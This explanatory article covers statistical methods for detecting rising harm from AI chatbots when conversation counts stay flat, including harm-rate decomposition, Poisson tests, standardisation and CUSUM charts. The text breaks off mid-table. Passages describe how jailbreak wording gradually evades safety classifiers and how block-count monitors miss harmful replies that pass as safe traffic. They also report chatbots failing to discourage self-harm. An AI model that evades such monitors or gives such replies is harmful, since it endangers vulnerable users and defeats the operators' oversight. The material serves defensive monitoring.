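# Detecting a rise in harm when exposure stays flat

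## How harm can rise while exposure stays flat

The harm from a risky activity depends on how much of it takes place and how dangerous each instance is. Road deaths, for example, can rise because people drive more or because each kilometre driven has become more dangerous. The yearly death count does not distinguish between these causes. In the second case, traffic may stay level while deaths rise, so an authority that monitors only traffic volume gets no warning.

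Companies that run AI chatbots face the same difficulty. Their logs show how many conversations take place each week and how many their filters stop, but the companies know much less about the harmful replies that get past the filters. If those replies become more frequent or more damaging while the number of conversations holds steady, the logs can look much the same as before.

### Exposure, outcome and harm rate

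*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. On a road, this may be a kilometre driven. For a chatbot, it may be any conversation or, more narrowly, a hazardous request, meaning one that would lead to a harmful reply if no safeguard acted. An exposure metric is the count or share an operator uses to track exposure. The outcome is the harm itself, counted as events and, where possible, graded by severity. The harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes divided by exposure.

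Older fields use the same ratio. Epidemiologists divide new cases of a disease by person-time. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* explains person-time as the total time people were under observation and free of the disease. Road researchers divide accidents or victims by exposure, and *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management* lists several units of exposure, including vehicles, drivers and trips. The choice of unit matters because the rate per driver can rise while the rate per trip stays level.

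From the definition of the harm rate follows an identity:

harm = exposure × harm rate

The equation is true by definition, because the rate is harm divided by exposure, so it can't explain why harm rose. It does show that if harm has risen and exposure has not, the harm rate must have risen. Calculating the rate can also put an alarming count in context. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm went up by two thirds, but the harm rate fell from 0.6 to 0.33 per conversation. Both sets of estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

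Road safety supplies a finer division. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of deaths as a product of three terms:

deaths = exposure × (injured ÷ exposure) × (deaths ÷ injured)

The intermediate quantities cancel, so this is also true by construction. Nilsson calls the second term risk and the third consequence, and notes that either can change while exposure stays the same. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a European guidance page on automated vehicles, uses the same three factors.

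For an AI safeguard the chain needs four. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed AI system from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or a safety classifier, a second model that labels a request or reply safe or unsafe and so decides what to block. The chain then reads:

harm = traffic × hazardous share × miss rate × harm per miss

Traffic is the number of conversations. The hazardous share is the fraction of them that contain a hazardous request. The miss rate is the share of hazardous requests that the safeguard lets through, and harm per miss is the average damage that results from a miss. More than one of these can change at once. Nilsson observes that driving speed affects both the risk of an accident and its consequence, and a new chatbot model could likewise change both the miss rate and the harm per miss.

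Traffic is usually the only one of the four factors that an operator knows exactly. The operator can estimate the hazardous share, but often with the same classifier that does the blocking. The miss rate on live traffic is harder to estimate, because missed requests are logged as "safe" along with millions of harmless ones. Tests with known hazardous requests measure the miss rate only for those requests, which may differ from what users send. Most of the harm from a miss happens outside the service, after the conversation has ended. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms such as AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited. There is also no settled method for collecting such data. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems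 in 2025 and recorded repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

### An invented operator

In an invented example, a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a week, and 15,000 of them contain one hazardous request each. The safeguard misses 2% of the hazardous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless conversations. Then the miss rate rises to 4%, and nothing else changes.

| Per week | Miss rate 2% | Miss rate 4% | Does the operator know it? |
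|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous requests | 15,000 | 15,000 | Only by estimate |
| Hazardous requests blocked | 14,700 | 14,400 | Only as part of total blocks |
| Misses | 300 | 600 | No |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 9,985 | 9,985 | Only as part of total blocks |
| Total blocks | 24,685 | 24,385 | Yes |

The hazardous share of 0.15% is at least plausible. Mengesha and colleagues quote OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. However, that figure counts users, and a person in distress has not necessarily made a hazardous request.

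Misses have doubled from 300 to 600, while total blocks have fallen by only 1.2%, from 24,685 to 24,385. The block rate, which is the share of all traffic that the safeguard stops, has gone from 0.247% to 0.244%. The same 300 cases change misses much more than blocks because a working safeguard catches nearly everything it is meant to stop, so blocks far outnumber misses. This difference is even larger when the safeguard is better.

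An attentive operator might not notice a fall of 300 blocks, because the count also varies by chance from week to week. Nilsson describes accidents with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, in which the variance equals the expected number. If blocks follow it, their standard deviation is the square root of 24,685, about 157, and the difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 222. A drop of 300 is then 1.35 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large in about one of every eleven pairs of weeks.

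If chance were the only source of variation, averaging over a month or two would reveal the drop in total blocks. But the other factors also drift. If users send 2% fewer hazardous requests (14,694 instead of 15,000), total blocks also fall to about 24,385, while misses fall slightly to 294. If the safeguard wrongly blocks 0.097% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, total blocks again fall to about 24,385, but misses stay at 300. The same drop could therefore mean that harm has doubled, that it has fallen slightly, or that it is unchanged and the service has improved for harmless users.

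The number of wrongful blocks can easily shift by that much, because it depends heavily on what harmless users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)*, which describes classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, reports a wrongful-block rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of much harder ones. If the invented safeguard wrongly blocked difficult chemistry questions at that higher rate, 1,150 fewer of them among 10 million conversations, perhaps because of a university holiday, would remove about 300 blocks.

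### Four routes to hidden worsening

The simplest way this can happen is through a higher miss rate, as in the table above. One cause is a change to the safeguard, such as a new threshold that makes the classifier block less readily. That change tends to reduce wrongful blocks too, so the total falls by more than 300. The other cause is a change in what users write. People find wording that the classifier labels safe, others copy it, and the classifier performs worse even though nobody has changed it.

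Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decay in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If the invented operator's detector missed its 15,000 weekly hazardous requests at those rates, it would miss 30 a week at the start and 825 a week at the end. Weekly blocks would fall by 795 over the nine months, or by about 20 from one week to the next, which is far less than chance variation. This gives only a rough idea of how large and gradual such a decay can be, because many hazardous requests contain no jailbreak, and because Piet and colleagues partly reconstructed the time course from votes on a website where people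 shared jailbreaks.

Misses can also double while the safeguard performs as before on every kind of request. Suppose that 14,000 of the 15,000 hazardous requests are easy, with a miss rate of 1%, and the remaining 1,000 are hard, with a miss rate of 16%. Misses are 140 plus 160, the same total of 300 as before. If the hard requests then grow to 3,000 and the easy ones shrink to 12,000, misses become 120 plus 480, or 600, and the overall miss rate rises from 2% to 4%. This is a mix shift, a change in the proportions of different kinds of exposure within an unchanged total. An engineer who re-ran last year's tests on easy and hard requests would find both miss rates unchanged. To tell a mix shift from a failing safeguard, an analyst has to compare the two periods with the mix held fixed.

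Whether a change counts as a mix shift or a rising miss rate depends on how finely the analyst sorts requests. If requests in the new wording are treated as their own category, with a high miss rate from the start, the decay that Piet and colleagues found is a mix shift. With broader categories, it is a rise in the miss rate within a category. The total harm is the same under either description, but new wording calls for retraining the classifier, whereas a shift towards a known hard topic may call for a separate safeguard on that topic.

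A rise in harm is hardest to detect when it comes from more severe harm per miss. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) grade each reply to a harmful request from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the reply the model would give without safeguards. Suppose the 300 missed replies have an average grade of 0.2, which makes 60 units of harm a week. If the average rises to 0.4, harm doubles to 120 units, while hazardous requests remain at 15,000, misses at 300 and blocks at 24,685. Even an operator who found and counted every miss would see no change without reading and grading the replies.

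The top grade on the grading scale, 1, stands for the reply the same model would give without safeguards, so its meaning changes when a company replaces its model with a more capable one. Two models may both score 0.2 even though the newer one's replies would be far more useful to a criminal. Measuring a trend in severity across model versions therefore requires a fixed reference, such as the older model's unrestricted reply.

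Finally, harm can rise while measured exposure stays flat because the exposure metric misses new hazardous requests. An operator cannot read 10 million conversations to count the hazardous requests, so it uses a classifier, usually the one that already does the blocking. The count of hazardous requests is then just the count of blocks. Suppose that 1,000 additional hazardous requests arrive each week in wording that the classifier always labels safe, while total traffic stays at 10 million. True hazardous requests rise from 15,000 to 16,000, and misses more than quadruple, from 300 to 1,300. Blocks fall from 24,685 to 24,684, because one fewer harmless conversation is wrongly blocked. In describing their monitor in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) say that such harm arrives as passed traffic and leaves the block count unchanged.

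The reason for the blindness is visible in an equation that Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use for the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Let θ be the true share of violating content, r the share of violations that a labelling model catches, and f the share of harmless content that it labels violating by mistake. The measured share is then

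measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

For the invented operator, the block rate is 0.98 × 0.0015 + 0.001 × 0.9985, or 0.24685%. The true hazardous share, θ, enters only as the product rθ, so a rise in θ with a matching fall in r leaves the product unchanged. With the new wording, θ has risen to 0.16% and r has fallen from 98% to about 92%, so the product is still 0.147%.

A statistical correction works only with a current value of r, which has to come from labels that do not depend on the classifier. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction, which solves the equation for θ. An operator who applies it with the old r of 98% gets an estimate of 14,999 hazardous requests, when the true number is 16,000. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act (2023)* notes more generally that prevalence estimates based solely on classifiers are biased, because classifiers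 err. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use scores from the enforcement models to help choose which content to examine, but not to label it. A separate language model labels the sample, and they check it against people's judgements. Without this separation, the exposure metric would tend to miss the same harmful content that the safeguard misses.

The equation also shows why the level of a classifier-based count means little. When violations are rare, much of the count is harmless content flagged by mistake. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of content is truly violating and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about half of all detections are false. In the invented example, 9,985 of the 24,685 blocks (40%) are of harmless conversations.

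### Volume of use and prevalence of hazardous content

Exposure can be measured in two ways, and harm can rise while either measure stays flat. The first is the volume of use, counted in users, conversations or requests. The second is the measured prevalence of hazardous content, which is the share of that volume that some procedure labels hazardous.

If hazardous requests double from 15,000 to 30,000 in a constant 10 million conversations and the miss rate stays at 2%, misses double to 600. An operator that tracks only the volume of use will not see this increase, but one that also counts blocks will see them rise from 24,685 to 39,370. Measured prevalence is therefore more informative than volume, but harm can still rise through any of the four routes above while prevalence stays flat or nearly flat. Prevalence barely changes when the miss rate doubles or the mix shifts, and it does not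 change at all when the misses only become more damaging. A flat prevalence figure is the weakest evidence that harm is stable when it comes from the safeguard's own classifier.

The word "prevalence" also causes confusion, because online platforms often use it for what their safeguards failed to stop. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks (2020)* defines it as the violating content on a network that enforcement did not catch, preferably weighted by views and, as a refinement, by severity. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that went to violating content. Both measure outcomes. In the invented example, this kind of prevalence is 300 misses in 10 million conversations, or 0.003%, and it doubles to 0.006% when the miss rate doubles. If it holds steady in a sound sample, that is reassuring about the number of misses. But a dashboard may also use "prevalence" for how common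 hazardous requests are before the safeguard acts, and a steady figure for that is not reassuring about misses.

Formal schemes can also misclassify cases where exposure is flat. Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into categories, and their basic grid places a rising harm rate with flat exposure under "Escalating", the category that requires the most urgent response. A second version allows for uncertainty by drawing many random values for harm and exposure. It treats a trend as flat when the change is within about 5%, and it counts any draw in which either trend is flat as "Unclassifiable", the category for insufficient evidence. A doubling of the harm rate under constant exposure would therefore move from "Escalating" to "Unclassifiable". An analyst who uses the second version needs to check the harm rate separately before setting such a case aside.

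None of this makes a flat metric evidence that harm is rising. Most services with steady numbers may be steady, and suspicion needs support from other evidence. A flat count is weak evidence in either direction, as the invented operator's case shows. Suppose weekly blocks vary around their mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, about 2% of the mean. A count of exactly 24,685 is then only 1.2 times as likely if the miss rate is still 2% as it is if the miss rate has doubled. For a rise in harm per miss, the ratio is exactly 1, because the expected count is the same. An operator who gave a hidden doubling of the miss rate one chance in twenty before looking at the week's blocks should put it at a little over 4% afterwards.

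## Separating a change in rate from a change in exposure

Block counts contain little information about misses, so an analyst has to count harmful outcomes directly to find out whether a service has become more dangerous. Serious outcomes are usually few, and small counts vary a good deal by chance. Suppose a service records 12 serious harms in one quarter and 21 in the next, with the same number of conversations in each. The observed harm rate has risen by 75%, but some or all of that rise may be due to chance.

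### The Poisson model

If harms follow the Poisson distribution, the count in a period scatters around the mean

expected events = exposure × rate

A handbook on cancer statistics from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, applies this model to cases of disease, with person-years as the exposure. It treats the exposure as known, so all the random error in an estimated rate comes from the number of cases. "Rate" here means the underlying rate, around which the observed rate varies randomly.

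Taking logarithms turns the model into a regression:

log(expected events) = log(exposure) + α + βx

For a comparison of two periods, x is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. exp(α) is the rate in the first period, and exp(β) is the rate ratio, the second period's rate divided by the first's. Statisticians call the term log(exposure) an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, which assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the harm. If the service had handled 10 million conversations in the first quarter and 14 million in the second, the same 12 and 21 harms would be 1.2 and 1.5 per million, a rate ratio of 1.25 instead of 1.75. *Do US Ambient Air Lead Levels Have a Significant Impact* also uses an offset to model counts of children with high blood lead in US counties. The offset is the number of children tested, so a county does not look worse merely because it tested more children.

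The logarithm of a Poisson count has a variance of roughly one divided by the count. With a events in the first period and b in the second, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from

rate ratio ÷ exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) to rate ratio × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

For 12 and 21 events, the square root is 0.36 and the interval runs from 0.86 to 3.56, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to more than a tripling of harm. The width of the interval does not depend on exposure, so 12 harms in ten million conversations give no more precise an estimate of the rate ratio than 12 harms in ten thousand.

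### The conditional binomial test

A more exact comparison starts from the total of 33 events. If exposure was equal and the rate did not change, each event was as likely to fall in the first period as in the second, like the toss of a fair coin. This follows from the Poisson formula. Let both periods have the same expected count μ. The probability of a events in the first and b in the second is

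(e^−μ μ^a / a!) × (e^−μ μ^b / b!)

The total n = a + b is also a Poisson count, with mean 2μ, so its probability is e^−2μ (2μ)^n / n!. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the split once the total is known:

n! / (a! b!) × (1/2)^n

This is the binomial distribution for n fair coin tosses. The unknown μ cancels, so the analyst can run the test without knowing how common harm normally is. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace the method to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski.

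For the service with 12 harms in the first quarter and 21 in the second, the one-sided p-value is the probability that 33 tosses of a fair coin give 21 or more heads, which is 0.081. If the rate had not changed, at least 21 of the 33 harms would fall in the second quarter about one time in twelve. The p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, but a split of 11 and 22 would have given 0.040. The one-sided test is valid only if the analyst was looking for a rise before seeing the counts. The calculation applies to two completed periods, not to repeated checks as data arrive.

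The same binomial formula can measure the evidence more directly than the p-value of 0.08, which is not the probability that the rate is unchanged. If the rate had doubled, each event would have had a two-thirds chance of falling in the second quarter, and the observed split would have been 3.2 times as likely as if the rate had not changed. An operator who considered only those two possibilities and had given a doubling a 5% chance should now give it about 15%. That is a modest increase, but the weekly block count in the earlier example slightly lowered the same probability.

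When exposure differs between periods, the test changes only in the probability that an event falls in each period if the rates are equal. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) sets this probability to the period's share of total observation time. Fay (2026), in the manual for the statistical software package *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. The first group has 47% of the exposure, so at equal rates it should have about 5.7 of the 12 events. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.042.

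The conditional test's false-alarm rate is usually below the nominal 5%, because the number of heads is a whole number and a cutoff rarely gives exactly 5%. With 33 events, the test rejects at 22 or more heads, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that the test stayed below its nominal error rate in every case they tried. They proposed an alternative that doesn't condition on the total and estimates the p-value from the two counts. The difference matters mostly when counts are tiny. If a buyer finds no weed seeds in a sample taken before shipping and three in a sample taken after, the two-sided p-value is 0.25 under the conditional test and 0.088 under the alternative.

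### Harms that come in clusters

Everything so far depends on the events being independent. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial on clinical trials, says this assumption is often implausible because one event may change the rate of later events in the same person. Counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Counts of chatbot harms are likely to be overdispersed, because a person who finds a prompt that works will probably use it again and may pass it on.

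If each person who gets past the safeguard obtains exactly three seriously harmful replies, the 12 and 21 harms came from 4 and 7 people, and only the people are independent. With equal exposure and no change in the rate, the probability that 7 or more of the 11 people would fall in the later period is 0.27, so little evidence of a rise remains. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates widens to between 0.51 and 5.98.

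If the variance is k times the mean, the true standard error is √k times the Poisson one. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, a paper on infectious disease, gives a formula for how often a Poisson interval then contains the true value. With a variance three times the mean, as in the example, an interval labelled 95% contains it only about 74% of the time. This error can affect whether a result is statistically significant. *Semi‐parametric analysis of overdispersed count and metric data with varying follow‐up times* reanalyses a trial of the antiviral drug acyclovir. Poisson regression gave a far smaller standard error than every other method and therefore a statistically significant treatment effect.

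An analyst cannot detect overdispersion from two totals alone, but can look for it by splitting each quarter into weeks and comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean. Counting affected users instead of harmful replies can avoid much of the problem. Negative binomial regression can also help, because it has an extra parameter for the additional variation. It replaced the Poisson models in the blood-lead analysis after those models showed overdispersion.

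### How many events a comparison needs

A comparison can also fail because there were too few harms to begin with. The interval formula gives the number needed. Let m be the expected number of events in the first period. If the rate doubles while exposure stays flat, the expected number in the second period is 2m. The logarithm of the rate ratio is then 0.693 on average, with a standard error of √(1/m + 1/(2m)) = √(1.5/m).

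A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed logarithm exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For 80% of results to clear that threshold, the true value has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors above it, which makes 2.487 in all. Setting 0.693 equal to 2.487 × √(1.5/m) gives

m = 1.5 × (2.487 / 0.693)² ≈ 19

An operator therefore needs about 19 baseline events, and an expected 38 or so in the second period, to have a good chance of recognising a doubling. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's exact power calculations agree closely. The table compares the approximation with the baseline event counts implied by their sample sizes, for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

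| True rise in the rate | Normal approximation | Conditional test | Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Doubling | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 63 | 66 | 62 |
| 25% | 223 | 232 | 224 |

Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, found in simulations that sample sizes from a normal approximation can fall slightly short of the target power. His method based on the conditional test guarantees that power but requires more data than necessary. Either is accurate enough for planning, since overdispersion usually matters more. If harms occur in clusters of three, the 19 events needed become 19 clusters, or 57 harms.

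By the same approximation, a test with only 12 baseline harms would detect a true doubling about 62% of the time and a true rise of 75% less than half the time. A non-significant result from counts this small is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. For the operator whose misses doubled from 300 to 600 a week, a full count would show the rise immediately. But if only one miss in a hundred is discovered, the operator sees 3 a week before the change and 6 after it, and needs between six and seven weeks of data from each period. Counting milder harms too would shorten the wait, but only if they rise and fall with the serious ones.

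### Standardisation and Kitagawa's decomposition

A rise in harm that is far too large to be chance may still have little to do with a weaker safeguard. In another hypothetical case, a service handles 1 million conversations in each of two periods. The share of long conversations rises from 5% to 10%. Harm per 10,000 conversations stays at 1 in short conversations and rises from 20 to 24 in long ones.

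| | Conversations, first period | Harms, first period | Conversations, second period | Harms, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 950,000 | 95 | 900,000 | 90 |
| Long | 50,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 240 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 195 | 1,000,000 | 330 |

Total exposure is flat, but the overall harm rate has risen by 69%. The rate has risen by no more than 20% in either group. The rest of the increase comes from a mix shift, meaning that a larger share of the exposure is now in the group with the higher harm rate.

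Demographers met this problem in the nineteenth century, when they compared death rates between districts with different shares of old people. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, credit the actuary Neison with a remedy in 1844, now known as direct standardisation. The analyst chooses one standard mix and applies each population's own group rates to it:

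standardised rate = sum over groups of (standard share × group rate)

With the first period's mix as the standard, the second period's rates would have produced 95 + 120 = 215 harms per million conversations. The first period's actual figure was 195, so the standardised rate ratio is 1.10. With the second period's mix as the standard, the first period's rates would have produced 290 harms per million, and the second period's actual figure was 330, so the ratio is 1.14. Both are far below the crude ratio of 1.69.

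A Poisson regression can make a similar adjustment by including conversation length as another term. In a textbook on cohort studies, Breslow and Day fit multiplicative models of this kind to cases and person-years classified by several factors. In the invented case, such a model gives a rate ratio of about 1.12. The model assumes that both groups share this ratio, although the actual ratio was 1.0 in short conversations and 1.2 in long ones.

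Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, went from adjusting a rate to dividing up its change. Her 1955 paper, *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates*, expresses the difference as two parts, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate as follows:

mix part = sum over groups of (change in share × average of the two rates)

rate part = sum over groups of (change in rate × average of the two shares)

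In the example, there are 50,000 fewer short conversations, at 1 harm per 10,000, which removes 5 harms. There are 50,000 more long ones, at an average of 22 per 10,000, which adds 110. The mix part is therefore 105. The rate in long conversations rose by 4 per 10,000, across an average of 75,000 conversations, so the rate part is 30. The two parts add up to the total increase of 135. Keiding and Clayton describe the rate part as the difference between the two periods' harms after direct standardisation to the average mix.

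The method requires only each group's share and harm rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that this helps where privacy prevents the release of individual records. An operator could likewise let outsiders check the calculation without showing them any conversations.

*A Note on Decomposing the Difference of Two Ratios*, an actuarial paper, shows how to test the two parts separately. If the harms follow the Poisson model, the mix part of 105 has a 95% interval of roughly 93 to 117, and the rate part of 30 has one of roughly −16 to 76. The mix part is more certain because the logs record the shares exactly. The overall rise is clear, but the evidence that long conversations became more dangerous is only suggestive.

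The averaging in Kitagawa's formulas is a convention. She also described a three-part version, which separates the effect of the new mix at the old rates (95 harms), the effect of the new rates at the old mix (20) and the interaction between the two changes (20). The two-part version splits the interaction equally between the mix and the rate. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the three-part form for its main results and the two-part form as an alternative. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for demographers, leaves out interactions to make the results easier to interpret. Other two-part formulas assign the whole interaction to either the mix or the rate. With the second period as the study population, the formula in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025)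 would attribute 95 harms to the mix and 40 to the rate. The reverse choice gives 115 and 20. An analyst who reports only "the rate effect" could therefore defend a figure of 20, 30 or 40.

### The choice of strata

The choice of groups, which statisticians call strata, creates a larger ambiguity. Suppose long conversations are either technical, with 10 harms per 10,000 conversations, or companionship, with 30, and neither rate changes. The first period has 25,000 of each, which gives the 100 harms in the table. The second has 30,000 technical and 70,000 companionship conversations, which gives the 240. If we treat these two kinds and shorter conversations as three strata, the calculation attributes all 135 additional harms to the change in mix, but if we don't divide the conversations, it attributes them all to a change in rate.

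Finer strata can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton describe a calculation that the Danish statistician Westergaard published in 1882. He compared the 341 deaths among Danish doctors in his study period with the number expected if they had died at the same rates as men in general. National rates for each age gave 301 expected deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gave 392, so the profession looked healthy. Rural doctors, however, still had more deaths than expected, 74 against 53.

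Westergaard advised dividing the material until further division no longer changed the result. This is difficult when harms are rare, because each division leaves fewer of them per stratum. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, from a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, shows how unstable a small component can be. Mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Kitagawa's method split this into a fall of 8.01 within birthweight bands and a rise of 0.45 from a worse mix of birthweights. When the researchers pooled several years at each end of the period, the mix component became a fall of 0.91. They also withdrew an earlier claim that about 95% of the improvement had come from within the bands, because percentages of a total mean little when the components have opposite signs.

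The split is arithmetic and does not identify a cause, whichever strata are used. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies Kitagawa's method to deaths of women and men, states that the method does not by itself establish any mechanism. In the chatbot example, suppose that the company released a more engaging model between the two periods and that people talked for longer as a result. The release would then have caused the 105 harms in the mix part as well as the 30 in the rate part, and an analyst who held conversation length fixed would leave out most of the harm it caused. Holding length fixed would be right if conversations had grown longer because of a school holiday instead.

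The numbers are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the table can decide between them. Keiding and Clayton attribute the general point to Simpson, who showed in 1951 that the right comparison for the same table can be stratified or unstratified, depending on which variable affects which. An experiment that gives the old and new models to randomly chosen users would separate the two explanations. Without such an experiment, the mix part is best read as showing where the harm grew.

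### Errors in denominators and reporting

All these methods take the counts as given. A wrong denominator biases the rate, and IARC's handbook treats that bias separately from random error, so a narrow confidence interval offers no protection against it. Suppose that a known share of true harms gets reported and that the log counts some multiple of true exposure. If there are no false reports, then

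measured rate ratio = true rate ratio × (change in reporting share ÷ change in counting multiple)

where each change is the second period's value divided by the first's. If only 40% of harms come to light in both periods, the error cancels. If the log counts every conversation twice in both periods, that error cancels too. Differences are less forgiving than ratios: with 40% reporting, the measured increase in the number of harms is only 40% of the true one.

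If the error changes between periods, it does not cancel. Suppose 30 serious harms occur in each of two quarters, but the company adds a prominent "report" button after the first, and the share that comes to light rises from 40% to 70%. The company then records 12 harms in the first quarter and 21 in the second, the same figures that opened this section, although nothing has become more dangerous. A p-value cannot distinguish this explanation from a real rise, because it addresses only chance. *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023* raises the same concern about its own decomposition, in which the rate part may reflect changes in detection or registration. Schemes that classify AI harms by their trends have the same problem because of the counts they use.

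Denominators can shift in the same way. If automated test traffic makes up 2 million of 10 million logged conversations and an engineer filters it out, the measured harm rate immediately rises by 25%. The opposite case is harder to notice. If real conversations fall from 9 million to 8 million while automated traffic grows from 1 million to 2 million, the exposure metric stays flat at 10 million. If the number of harms also stays the same, the measured harm rate doesn't change, even though the rate per real conversation has risen by 12.5%.

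Some errors distort the rate ratio even when they stay constant, such as a fixed number of false reports. If 5 of the 12 recorded harms and 5 of the 21 were false, the true counts were 7 and 16, and the rate ratio was 2.3, not 1.75. Classifier-based counts are distorted in the same way, which is why the invented operator's total blocks rose by only 59% when hazardous requests doubled.

A reporting share that stays constant over time can also distort the measured harm rate if it differs between strata. Suppose the true harm rate is the same in short and long conversations, but 10% of harms are reported in short ones and 50% in long ones. If long conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall share of harms reported rises from 12% to 14%. The measured harm rate then rises by a sixth with no change in the true rate. Comparing the periods within each stratum removes this error.

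The most direct check on a change in reporting is to apply the new procedure to the old period. If reviewers using the new rules go back through the first quarter's records and find 20 serious harms where the old rules had found 12, the like-for-like comparison is 20 against the new period's 21. This check works for a change in labelling rules if the old records survive, but it cannot recover harms that users never reported because the reporting button did not yet exist.

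## Detecting a rising rate as the data arrive

The tests described so far compare two periods that are already over. An operator who wants to stop a rise in harm early will look at new counts every week, but an ordinary test repeated every week soon gives a false alarm.

### Repeated testing

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If an operator applied such a test each week to that week's data alone, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Tests on a running total share data from week to week, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson showed that ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% across ten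 looks requires a threshold of 1.07% at each.

McPherson's correction requires the analyst to fix the number of looks at the data in advance, but monitoring a safeguard has no planned end. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that repeated testing at a fixed level can bring the false-positive rate to 100% if the data never run out. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no true effects and tested for effects after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous monitoring kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

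An alarm rule must balance false alarms against detection delay, the time between a real worsening and the alarm. The invented operator discovers one miss in a hundred, and so records about 3 a week before the miss rate doubles and 6 a week afterwards. If the alarm goes off whenever a single week has 7 or more recorded misses, false alarms come about once in 30 weeks, and the average delay after a doubling is 2.5 weeks. Raising the limit to 9 reduces false alarms to about once in 263 weeks but increases the average delay to 6.5 weeks. Both rules ignore earlier weeks, so three weeks in a row with 6 recorded misses would trigger neither, even though chance produces 18 or more where 9 are expected only about once in 190 times.

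### The CUSUM chart

The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one week to the next. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, credit Lucas with the version for Poisson counts, which updates a score S each week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) ln R − m(t)(R − 1))

Here x is the number of events in the week, m is the number expected from that week's exposure at the old rate, and R is the rate ratio the analyst wants to detect. S starts at zero and triggers the alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold.

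The weekly step is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the rate has risen by a factor of R, the probability of x events is e^(−Rm) (Rm)^x / x!. If the rate hasn't changed, it is e^(−m) m^x / x!. Dividing the first by the second gives R^x e^(−m(R − 1)), whose logarithm is x ln R − m(R − 1). A positive step means the week's count was more probable under the higher rate.

With m = 3 and R = 2, the step is 0.693x − 3. It averages −0.92 while the true rate is 3 a week and +1.16 once the rate has doubled to 6, so reaching a threshold of 4 takes roughly four weeks after the doubling. In the following invented run, the rate doubles at the start of week 4.

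| Week | True weekly rate | Misses found | Step | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +0.47 | 0.47 |
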